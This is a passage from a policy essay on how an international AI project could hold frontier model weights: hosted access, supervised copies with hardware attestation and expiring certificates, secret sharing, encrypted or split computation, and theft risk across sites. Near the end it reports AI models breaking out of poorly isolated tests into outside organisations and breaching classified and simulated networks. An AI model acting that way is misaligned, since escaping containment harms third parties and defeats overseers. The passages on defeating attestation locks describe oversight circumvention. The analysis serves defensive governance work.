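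Belfield and Forethought both discuss this leverage, but mainly as a way for allies to get into a project. Using it to protect their access afterwards would be harder, because a host can switch off a model within hours, but its installed chips keep working while an embargo takes effect. Still, with a new cluster due every year or two, a host without new chips might soon miss a generation, which would be a serious loss for a country trying to stay ahead of China. Stopping deliveries of lithography machines would take longer to hurt the host, because existing factories would keep producing chips.

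The leverage is also unevenly spread. The Netherlands has ASML, while New Zealand has nothing comparable and would have to hope for the Dutch government to give up export revenue on its behalf. A treaty could oblige the supplier countries to act for any member wrongly cut off, but they might break that promise too. Taiwan makes the chips themselves, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding members to make China more likely to join.

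Washington could retaliate too. American firms design the leading chips, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China. Belfield doubts that they could replace that protection alone or with British and French help. The United States is also paying TSMC to build factories there. Belfield is unsure how well this will work, but any success would weaken the allies' position.

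Forethought argues that such threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining. That may be true at the founding, but it is less convincing later, if an American president is deciding whether to seize the model and believes that sole control of it would bring lasting dominance. Mutual dependence would work better in ordinary disputes, such as a quarrel over prices or a hasty export order, where the host has little to gain and a call from the Dutch government might be enough.

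The choice of host therefore matters as much as the wording of the guarantee. A medium-sized European country would need its partners for trade, defence and chips, so breaking the guarantee would harm it much more than it would harm the United States. If it belonged to the EU, it would also be subject to a court that can fine governments. But a European project without American membership, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose, would still need chips designed in the United States, so the US government could slow it by refusing export licences.

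## The case for copies held under supervision

A member that doubts its partners' guarantees might ask to run the model at home and accept conditions in return. Under Belfield's second option, the project would transfer the weights to a licensed body in each member country. This body, either a company or a public agency, would fine-tune the model for local purposes and offer it through its own API. Inspectors would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the weights or train the model in ways that gave it dangerous capabilities.

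With a supervised copy, a member would keep its ministries' questions in the country and get faster replies than with remote use, and no partner could end the service just by closing an account. The other members would keep more control than they would over a full copy. Belfield makes the transfer conditional on a sufficiently secure information system but does not design one. Without such a system, a supervised copy would be a full copy restricted only by contract.

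### Where the uranium comparison breaks down

Belfield completes his comparison with shipments of low-enriched uranium by proposing an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to oversee the project, the transfers and the licensed bodies. He also recalls that President Eisenhower suggested an international bank to take custody of fissile material. Governments instead created the IAEA, whose inspectors check material that states continue to hold. That history suggests governments will accept inspection more readily than they will give up possession, which is a political argument for supervised copies.

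The comparison with uranium is weaker as a guide to inspection, because copying a file leaves nothing missing and because inspectors would have less time to respond to a theft. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, so a government that diverts a delivery still has months of work ahead, and inspectors have time to raise the alarm. Stolen weights need no further work and can run the same day on any suitable machines.

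Technical locks are meant to make weights more like fuel, usable only in an approved machine and only for a limited time.

### From delivery to expiry

The project would encrypt the weights before they left its site, with a different key for each member. A courier or a network could then carry the file, and a thief who intercepted it would be unable to read the weights. Encryption would also keep them from the host government (the member on whose territory the copy sits), as long as it has only the disks. This protection ends once the model runs, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them.

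The project would therefore withhold the key until it knew which machine would receive it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs how such a check works on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip during manufacture. The chip signs a report of 64 records, which contain digital fingerprints of components such as its firmware and settings. A verifier checks the signature and compares the records with reference values from Nvidia. If everything matched, the project would send the key in a form that only the protected part of the machine could open.

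This would stop an administrator at the licensed body, or a hacker who had taken over its operating system, from loading the weights onto an ordinary computer. Belfield describes a location check that could reveal whether somebody had moved the approved chips. A nearby station sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond shows the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, though it can't show who controls the room the chip is in.

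The machine's signed proof also covers the program that will run the model. The project would use this proof to check the member, whereas under central custody members could use one to check the project. The project would release the key only to a program that had the agreed misuse filter and no function for exporting the weights, so a licensed company could not quietly substitute its own program. But the proof covers only what the machine loaded at launch, and an approved program can still contain a flaw. The member's experts would insist on examining the program because it would handle state secrets. If they found a flaw that exposed the weights, their government might prefer not to report it.

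The approved program could keep signed, numbered logs of how much text it produced, when it restarted and what fine-tuning it carried out. These logs would mainly guard against misuse by the licensed body's staff and customers. They would also help against a member that trained a smaller model on the answers, because the operator best placed to notice the flood of requests would now be in that member's own country. The host government could stop the logs from leaving, but the other members would notice that they were missing. The government would also have good reason to withhold its officials' requests, so inspectors might have to work from totals.

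To fine-tune the model, the member could submit training data to the protected machine, where an approved program would train the model and test the result before anyone could use it. This would prevent a careless company from training away the model's refusals. Writing the rule for what training to allow would be harder than enforcing it, because a cybersecurity agency's collection of attack code can teach a model to defend a network or to break into one. Belfield also mentions chips with deliberately slow connections, which are hard to combine for a frontier training run. They would do little to prevent fine-tuning, which needs far less hardware. Once the host government had readable weights, it could train them on other machines without any of these limits. A model that resisted such changes would help, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025)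 lists modification-resistant models among the problems that still need research.

Inspectors could count the chips in the building, match their identities to the records, examine seals and look for undeclared machines. Regular visits would make tampering riskier for a company that could lose its licence. A host government has more ways to get around inspections, since it issues the visas, can delay entry, and can order local staff to help it and keep quiet. If the project employed the staff, the government would have fewer people to command, but it could still send police into the building.

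The last safeguard is expiry. The protected program might need a new certificate from the project every 30 days and erase the key if none arrived. To stop the host from reusing an old certificate or turning back the clock, each certificate would have to include a new random number generated inside the protected hardware. Expiry protects the other members if the host leaves the project, bars the inspectors or falls to a coup, without anyone having to enter the building. It has no effect on a readable copy the host has already taken.

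### How far the hardware can be trusted

Manufacturers developed confidential computing largely for customers who rent machines from a cloud company. The cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own hardware and would lose its customers if they found out. A government that wants an unrestricted copy of a frontier model has a much stronger motive, and it keeps the machines on its territory for years.

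The technology has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 AI chip protects data travelling between it and the main processor, but not data in its memory or on direct links to other AI chips. The next generation, Blackwell, added both protections, but when the study appeared in September 2025, no cloud provider offered those chips in protected mode.

By June 2026, two engineers at Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing services, had measured how much the technology slows a machine with eight Blackwell chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off. Models ran 1–3% slower with careful configuration, but could run 30–40% slower with standard software. Training slowed by 10–13%, because the chips exchange more data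 and have to encrypt it.

Each chip had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the machine could hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. At two bytes each, the model would need a second machine, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much encrypting traffic between machines slows the model down. Speed is no longer a strong objection to supervised copies, at least for models that fit in one machine. The benchmark did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

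Gu and colleagues examined the protection on a single H100. They found that it encrypts most bulk transfers but exposes some information about the timing and order of operations. They could not confirm how it protects the route that carries the model weights, because Nvidia keeps that software closed. A treaty could require Nvidia to let the members' experts inspect it, which would be a reasonable condition for a project that bought chips worth billions.

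Belfield's plan for distributing hardware would make this problem worse. When the project bought a new generation of chips, it could sell or transfer the previous one to the licensed bodies. The chips with the oldest protections would then be in the buildings where the project had the least control. If the project moved to Blackwell and passed on its H100s, for example, the licensed bodies would be running the weights on chips with unprotected memory.

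Physical access is the most serious difficulty. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack on the protections in Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, someone with access to the machine could also use the attack to undermine Nvidia's protection, which relies on those processors. Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is what such technology is supposed to guard against.

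The objection is decisive for a supervised copy, because whoever owns the building can always get to the machine. Asad and Grunseid's test machine used a processor from one of the families that Intel named as covered by the research. Later processors may resist this particular attack, but a government cannot rely on protection against a class of attacks that the manufacturer excludes.

The design that Gu and colleagues studied also does not cover attacks in which somebody opens the chip to read its internal connections. These attacks are difficult and often destroy the chip, which deters most criminals more than it deters a state. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt to extract the key has a 1% chance of success and otherwise ruins the chip. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is then 95%. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, those attempts would cost $12 million, whereas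 Belfield expected training runs to cost billions within a few years. A patient government could hide its attempts among the chips that large clusters regularly lose to ordinary faults, although inspectors would notice if 300 registered chips disappeared at once.

The locks should therefore work well against outside thieves and dishonest companies, but they would mostly just delay a determined host government and provide a chance of detecting it. Reuel and colleagues also list tamper-resistant hardware and enforcing limits on chip use as open problems. Until researchers solve them, members would be wise to treat a supervised copy in a technically advanced state as a full copy that the state has not yet unlocked. The same copy would be much safer in a small country without a chip laboratory.

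### The model at Los Alamos

The US government already runs a company's model on its own isolated network. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) that it would install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and the weights of the model o3 in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong.

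Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by late August o3 was running on a classified network for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Planned uses of the machine, Venado, included studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an AI accelerator, about a hundred times the minimum that a trillion-parameter model needs. Vox heard that demand was overwhelming from the start and that staff soon came to depend on the model, which makes a cut-off more disruptive.

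The delivery shows that a company will let the weights of a leading model leave its own data centres if it trusts the customer. Here the customer was the company's own government, so the delivery crossed no border and required no treaty. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Neither its announcement nor the laboratory's mentions technical locks, outside inspectors or an expiry date, so supervision at Los Alamos appears to rest on people and an agreement.

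Members have the strongest reason to want their own copies for defence and intelligence work, but an international project would find it hard to supervise the classified sites where this work is done. A machine on a classified network cannot contact the project for a new certificate, so a courier would have to bring one. Security officers would want to examine every log before it left the site, and foreign inspectors would need access to some of the country's most secret buildings.

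### A lock that others can let expire

If copies expired unless their certificates were renewed, weights would be more like reactor fuel, which has to be replenished, and the supplier could again stop a member's supply by withholding renewal. A member that asked for a copy in case its partners cut it off would then depend on those partners for the next certificate.

The length of the certificate determines how much protection the member gets. Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable for about 19 days in June 2026. If a member received a 30-day certificate on a fixed date each month, the certificate would have an 11 in 30 chance of outlasting a 19-day interruption that began at a random moment. If the project issued a new 30-day certificate every day, the member would always have at least 29 days left, enough to outlast the interruption. But a government that seized power and expelled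 the inspectors could also keep using the model for those 29 days. A one-year certificate would give a wrongly excluded member time to find another model, but would also give a hostile government a year to misuse this one.

Negotiators could instead let the model run unless the project orders it to stop, but the host government could then block the order by unplugging a cable. If the model needs regular approval to keep running, unplugging the cable doesn't help the host because the model would stop without approval. However, whoever issues the approvals can switch off the copy by withholding them.

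The project would share that power with Nvidia and the American government. The hardware check depends on Nvidia's signatures and reference values. The project could store the existing values, but it would need new ones whenever Nvidia updated the firmware, and an American order could stop Nvidia from supplying them. A member might therefore lose a copy in its own capital because of an American decision, even if the project wanted to renew that copy.

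A member that foresaw such a cut-off would have a reason to prepare to break the lock. After a dispute, the states most able to break it would keep the model, and less capable states would lose it even if they had kept to the terms. Joint custody would spread the power to renew among several members, which could stop one hostile partner from ending the service but would not help a member that most of its partners had turned against.

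## The case for joint custody of locked weights

Supporters of joint custody see two advantages in a lock that no government can open alone. A host that seized the file could not read it. If the host cut off its partners, enough of them acting together could unlock another copy and run the model elsewhere. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, compare this kind of control to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. They expect it to appeal to partners who have pooled data, computing or researchers to build a model.

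### Six members out of nine

MacAskill's plan for Forethought has nine founding members: the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought intends this arrangement, like the kill switches, mainly to guard against an American seizure of the data centres.

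Unlocking the weights takes two-thirds of the nine founders, so any six can unlock them and any four can block it. The United States needs five partners to unlock the weights and three to block. The Five Eyes are one member short of unlocking the weights by themselves, and the four chip countries can block without any other founder.

A vote on releasing the weights would work differently, because votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. A release needs two-thirds of the votes, and everyone else combined has 48%, so the United States can block a release on its own. It has no such veto over the lock, because six of its eight partners could unlock the weights even if the United States had voted against releasing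 them.

The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a release, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The omission could matter because companies can buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then approve a release alone, and the lock would be the only remaining barrier.

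Negotiators could make the lock match the voting rules by encrypting the weights twice. The United States would hold one key, and any five of the other eight founders could together produce the second. The United States could then block decryption on its own but would need five other founders to unlock the weights. It would probably prefer this version, but its partners could no longer restart the model without it, so they would lose one of the two advantages of joint custody. The original version fits the plan better, since Forethought describes the plan's core idea as giving the other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs daily business.

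### How to share a secret

MacAskill suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose, for example, that the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The first member receives f(1) = 10. The second receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2 modulo 11, and the third receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5. The secret is 7, the height of the line at x = 0, a point no member receives.

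Two members can reconstruct the line. The value goes from 10 in the first share to 2 in the second, a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third members' values differ by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The first member knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. The secret is 7 if the slope is 3, 6 if the slope is 4, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Since each slope was equally likely, each secret is too.

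For a threshold of 6 of 9, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients, f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵, where s is the secret. Six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible secret equally likely. A real scheme replaces 11 with a very large prime.

Each share has to be about as long as the secret. If the members split two terabytes of weights this way, they would have nine two-terabyte files and would need to combine six of them to recover the weights. It is much easier to encrypt the weights once with a 32-byte key and split the key instead. The nine shares then total about 288 bytes, and the members can keep the encrypted file in as many places as they like.

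Members can also renew their shares without changing the secret. In the example, they could add the line 4x, which is zero at x = 0. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, which lie on the line 7 + 7x, and the secret is still 7. A spy who steals one share before a renewal and another after it cannot combine them to recover the secret.

### The weights have to be readable somewhere

Secret sharing, like any encryption of stored weights, stops protecting the weights once the model runs. If six members assemble the key and decrypt the file in a data centre, the host of that data centre no longer needs their shares. Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem, meaning that whoever receives a piece of information controls what happens to it next. MacAskill would put half of the project's computing in the United States, so the decrypted weights would probably end up on the territory of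 the government that the lock is meant to restrain.

The weights are also readable before anyone locks them, because the chips change them at every step of training. Encrypting the finished model achieves little if the host has kept an earlier copy.

Plain secret sharing is good enough for a reserve copy. Several countries could store the encrypted file and open it only if the host cut off the service. This would give the partners collectively some of the insurance of a full copy, without any single government holding a usable one in the meantime. Controlling the model in daily use needs other methods.

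Members could send their shares to a protected chip instead of to a person. Each member would check the chip's signed proof of what it is running, as with a supervised copy, and encrypt its share so that only this chip could read it. The chip would assemble the key internally. It could also require a new permission every week, signed jointly by six members. Known cryptographic methods can produce such a signature from shares without ever assembling the signing key.

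The owner of a building that houses a supervised copy can attack the machine. This weakness is worse here, because a scheme to restrain the US government would rely on American hardware in American buildings.

### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Two cryptographic techniques can run a model without ever making its weights readable. In secure multi-party computation, the members keep the weights as shares, and their computers calculate on the shares. They can add two secrets without exchanging messages. Suppose a second secret, 2, has the shares 3, 4 and 5, from the line 2 + x. Each member adds its two shares, and the results are 2, 6 and 10 modulo 11. These lie on the line 9 + 4x, whose secret is 9, the sum of 7 and 2, and nobody has learned either number. To multiply two secrets, the computers have to exchange messages, and some other steps in a language model need many rounds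 of messages.

The second technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is encrypted too. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* that several parties can share the decryption key and so keep control over how the model is used. An American data centre could run the encrypted model, but it would need its partners' help to read any answer.

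This would be close to ideal if it were not so slow. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems that use one or both techniques. The largest model that anyone has run under conventional protection has 13 billion weights. That record dates from 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. They took four systems and estimated how long larger models would need for each token:

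| Method | 7–13 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two computers using keys prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three computers holding shares | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two computers combining both techniques | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, 32 questions at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
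| Homomorphic encryption, one question | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. With three computers holding shares, a 500-token answer from the 405-billion-weight model would take about 54 days. The times for the fastest method understate the total because they leave out the preparation. For the largest model, a trusted dealer would have to create and deliver about 4.9 terabytes of keys for each query.

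Governments could solve only part of the problem by paying for better cables. The three computers would exchange about 119 gigabytes for each token, which would take nearly ten seconds even at 100 gigabits per second. Better mathematics is helping, but slowly. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time of the fastest method by 26% on a small language model. Making the method a thousand times faster would take about 23 successive improvements of that size.

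Nine governments that distrust one of their members would need more computation than the table shows. Most of the systems in it use two or three computers, and *Federated Inference* (2026) found that cryptographically secure multi-party runs of small models took even longer, before counting any network delay. Das and colleagues also count a model as private if the customer cannot see the weights, so the server may still hold them in readable form. Joint custody has to hide the weights from the server as well, which takes more computation.

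A more basic problem is that only four of the 62 systems are designed for participants who cheat. Another 55 rely on the assumption that every participant follows the procedure and at most tries to learn from what it sees. A government willing to seize a data centre would also be willing to send false messages. For now, members can use these techniques on a 32-byte key but not on a frontier model.

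### Giving each site only part of the model

Martic and colleagues proposed dividing the model instead of encrypting it, which takes much less computation. One party holds the first layers and another holds the rest. The first party runs its layers and sends the intermediate numbers to the second, which finishes the calculation. During training, the second party sends corrections back. Neither can use the model alone, so each has to consent to every answer.

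The delay from splitting a model between sites is tolerable. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tested models divided between a local machine and a remote one, with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds between them. With a model of 12 billion weights, the remote chip added 21 milliseconds and the software about 20, for a speed of roughly eight tokens a second. The sites exchange little data, an estimated 32 kilobytes per token for a model with 405 billion weights. A chain of nine countries would be slower for each user, but every site could work on other requests while it waited.

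Dividing the weights protects the model only as long as the missing part is hard to replace. To measure this, Martic and colleagues trained image-recognition and game-playing models, erased one layer, and retrained them. Recovering full performance often took about 40% of the original training cost, which would be $4 billion for a model that cost $10 billion to train. That would deter most thieves but probably not a determined government. Partial recovery was often much cheaper, and a slightly worse model might serve a government's purpose just as well. Martic and colleagues also warn that faster methods probably exist.

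A host would also have more information than the missing-layer experiments assumed. For every request over months or years, it would see the numbers it sent to its partners' layers and the numbers that came back, and it could train a replacement to imitate those layers. In one of the game-playing experiments, recordings of the trained model's play made the missing layer much easier to restore.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) addresses a different attack, in which a participant repeatedly leaves and rejoins to collect the parts one at a time. Its defence is to have neighbouring sites regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, suppose one site multiplies a number by 6 and the next by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. If they change to 12 and 2.5, the result is the same, but someone who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 multiplies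 by only 15. The real method uses large random matrices and their inverses.

A change every 30 seconds made a small model about 3% slower, and 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the quality of its answers. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a complete set of mismatched parts by further training, which took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch.

These tests were simulations on single machines, with models of up to about a billion weights. More importantly for joint custody, they assume that any attacker controls only a small share of the computing, whereas MacAskill's plan gives the United States half. Suppose the project divides the model into eight parts, keeps four copies of each, and places each copy at random, with a 50% chance of it being in the United States. The United States would then have about a 60% chance of holding at least one copy of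 every part at the same moment. Those parts would fit together, so the regular changes would not protect the model. The treaty would have to rule out random placement and specify parts that may never run on American soil.

Dividing the model also creates new problems. When a ministry asks a question, the intermediate numbers pass through its partners' buildings. Das and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed users' inputs from such numbers, and have recovered weights from related schemes that relied on shuffling. Long and colleagues concede that their method prevents anyone from inspecting the weights, which would make work harder for safety testers on a project that promises extensive testing.

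If each of the nine founders held a different ninth of the model, any one of them could block its use. To restore the threshold of six, the project could cut the model into 126 parts and give each part to a different group of four founders. Any six founders would then have every part between them, and any five would lack exactly one. Each founder would store 56 parts, or 44% of the model.

Five founders who pooled their shares would hold 125 of the model's 126 parts, whereas pooling five shares of a key would reveal nothing about the key. Martic and colleagues found that recovering a model from some of its parts was easier in networks with skip connections, which carry information past a layer. Language models also have these connections, so the five founders might be close to a working model. Reuel and colleagues rightly list shared model governance among the open problems of technical AI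 governance, given weaknesses like these.

### Where the weights sit during training

A project could lose joint custody before the model is finished, depending on how the sites share the training. Most collaborative projects use data parallelism, in which every site holds all the weights and trains on different data. The sites regularly combine their changes to keep the copies alike. Some versions need these exchanges only rarely, so they can work over slow connections between countries. But each host has a full copy throughout training, including a copy of the final weights, which no later vote can take back.

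Pipeline parallelism instead gives each site a block of consecutive layers. The sites pass intermediate results forwards and corrections backwards, so none of them needs the complete weights. They must communicate much more often, which until recently made this method impractical over ordinary connections. Researchers have since found ways to compress the traffic and used them in a public training run, and Long and colleagues now consider the method well established. When Long and colleagues added their regular changes to the weights, training slowed by only 1.6%, though they tested this on small, old model designs.

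Large training runs often combine the two methods, using several pipelines that each contain all the layers and work on different data. If each country hosts one pipeline, every country has a full copy of the weights, but if each hosts a different block of layers from all the pipelines, none does. Both arrangements can use the same number of machines and the same training method, so a treaty that specifies only how much computing each member hosts does not settle who has custody of the weights.

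Backups need the same attention as the training itself. A training run regularly saves its progress so that it can restart after a fault. If all the saved parts go to one storage site, that site has the complete weights, however carefully the project has divided the training.

### Deadlock, lost shares and collusion

Any four of the nine founders can block an unlocking by refusing or failing to reply. If each has a 90% chance of replying within a day, independently of the others, at least six will reply in time 99% of the time, whereas all nine will do so only 39% of the time, which makes a rule requiring all nine much less reliable. In real disputes, though, founders do not act independently. A quarrel over chip exports could quickly turn the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany into a blocking group.

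Deadlock matters little if the members vote only once, to open a reserve copy. But if a running model needs new permission every week, any four founders could shut down the service for everyone. The project could set a lower threshold for renewals. If six founders had to agree to start the model but only four to keep it running, six would have to refuse renewal to stop it. This would better protect hospitals and tax offices from a shutdown by a minority, but a host with three allies could also keep a dangerous or seized model running.

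The founders can lose three shares and still recover the key. If a fourth is lost through fire, a coup or carelessness, nobody can read the encrypted weights again. As long as six shares survive, their holders can issue replacements, so the members would need to test their shares regularly to discover losses in time. A government might also pretend to have lost its share to block an unlocking without admitting it.

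When a member leaves, the others can renew their shares so that the departing member's old share doesn't work with the new ones. But the old shares still work with one another, and copies of the old encrypted file may still exist. At least four founders must destroy their old shares to make the remaining old ones useless, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted its 32-byte share.

Collusion is harder to detect than deadlock. Six governments that combined their shares in secret would get the same key as six following the treaty, and the other three might never find out. The members could keep the shares inside devices that record every use, but each government would keep its own device in its own vault. The United States would need five partners to assemble the key, and several of the other eight members rely on it for their defence.

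A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes it easier to block access or lose the key. If eight of the nine shares were required, the United States would need seven partners to unlock the weights, but any two founders could block access, and losing two shares would make the key unrecoverable.

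## How much security is lost with each additional site

A thief needs only one readable copy of the weights, so the risk of theft depends on both the number of sites that hold one and how well each site protects it. Giving each of nine members a full or supervised copy requires at least nine sites. Central custody could require only one, although a project that serves whole countries might need several data centres. Under joint custody, only the sites that run the model count towards the total, because the others store only the encrypted file.

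### Nine copies instead of one

Suppose the weights have a probability p of being stolen from any one site in a given year, and each site's risk is independent of the others. The chance that none of n sites has a theft that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, the risk is 2% with one site and about 17% with nine. Over five years, those figures rise to about 10% and 60%. These percentages only illustrate the formula, since nobody knows the real risk at sites that don't exist yet.

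If one of the nine sites is poorly secured and has a 20% risk, the total rises to about 32%. Halving the risk at the other eight would lower the total only to 26%, while reducing the poorly secured site's risk to match theirs would lower it to 17%. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists additional, less secure copies among the routes to stealing a model's weights, and warns that thieves can take such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

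Each of nine sites would have to reduce its risk to about 0.2% for the nine together to be as safe as one site with a 2% risk.

### What the formula leaves out

Sites that run the same software share its flaws, so each additional site adds less risk than it would if the sites' risks were independent. States invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used programs because they can use each flaw in many operations. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief finds a flaw that opens every site, and a separate 1% chance of a theft at each site. The annual risk of theft is then about 2% with one site and just under 10% with nine. If the 2% risk at each site were independent, the total for nine sites would be about 17%.

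Operators often install different equipment at different sites so that one fault cannot stop the whole service. Such variety has the opposite effect on secrecy, because it gives a thief nine different sets of defenses to try, and defeating any one of them is enough. Variety does help within a single site, where the thief has to get past every defense in turn.

The formula also assumes that thieves attack every site. A criminal group with enough people for only one operation a year would pick the weakest site, so the total risk in the example would be 20% rather than 32%. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, so they could easily attack all nine sites. But they run only a handful of top-priority operations, so with more sites they might have to choose which ones to attack at that level.

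Extra sites add more risk when the security budget is fixed, because each site gets less money. If halving a site's budget doubled its risk, a budget that could hold one site to a 2% risk of theft would leave nine sites at 18% each, with an 83% chance of at least one theft. The real effect should be milder, because sites can share designs and warnings, and members would probably pay for some of their own protection. Experienced staff are harder to share, since the higher levels of security require people who have dealt with foreign intelligence services, and AI companies already want to hire them. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

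Some members might protect a copy better than the project could, because their intelligence agencies have decades of practice in defending secret networks and the project would be a new international organisation. But adding even an excellent site raises the total risk a little, unless it replaces a worse one.

State control does not guarantee good security either. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. A US official confirmed only that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

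Guards cannot protect the weights from a government that decides to pass them on, perhaps to an ally outside the project or to a national company that it hopes will catch up. Adding a 1% yearly chance of such a decision to the 2% risk of theft brings the total to 3% for one holder and 24% for nine. These decisions would not be independent, since a trade war could provoke several members at once. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief and warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

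### The attackers a site has to withstand

The value of p depends on who wants the weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues, who wrote the RAND report, defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, and capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
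| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The few operations that such a state puts first |

The security levels are based on 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights and on interviews with about 30 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

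The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. National copies would make a number that low very hard to achieve, since 20 people at each of nine sites would total 180 people.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at SL5 as an operation comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, supported by access that a state has built up over decades. A joint project would be an obvious target for it.

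The leading companies do not claim to be ready for state-level theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it covers state-sponsored programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic leaves protection against state-level theft to a higher standard that it expects to need later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes these passages, criticises the company for not setting a measurable threshold for its security.

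According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that outside security reviews had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 and judged their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers. This would be modest progress since 2024, when Belfield wrote that no company met SL3.

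The companies have also been slow to notice some of their failures. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly isolated tests, in some cases as early as April. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that many security specialists would see this as "sloppy" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Failing to contain a model is different from failing to prevent a theft, but a company that takes three months to notice a containment failure might also be slow to notice a theft.

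The risk at each site may also rise as AI models get better at hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model had failed every time. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

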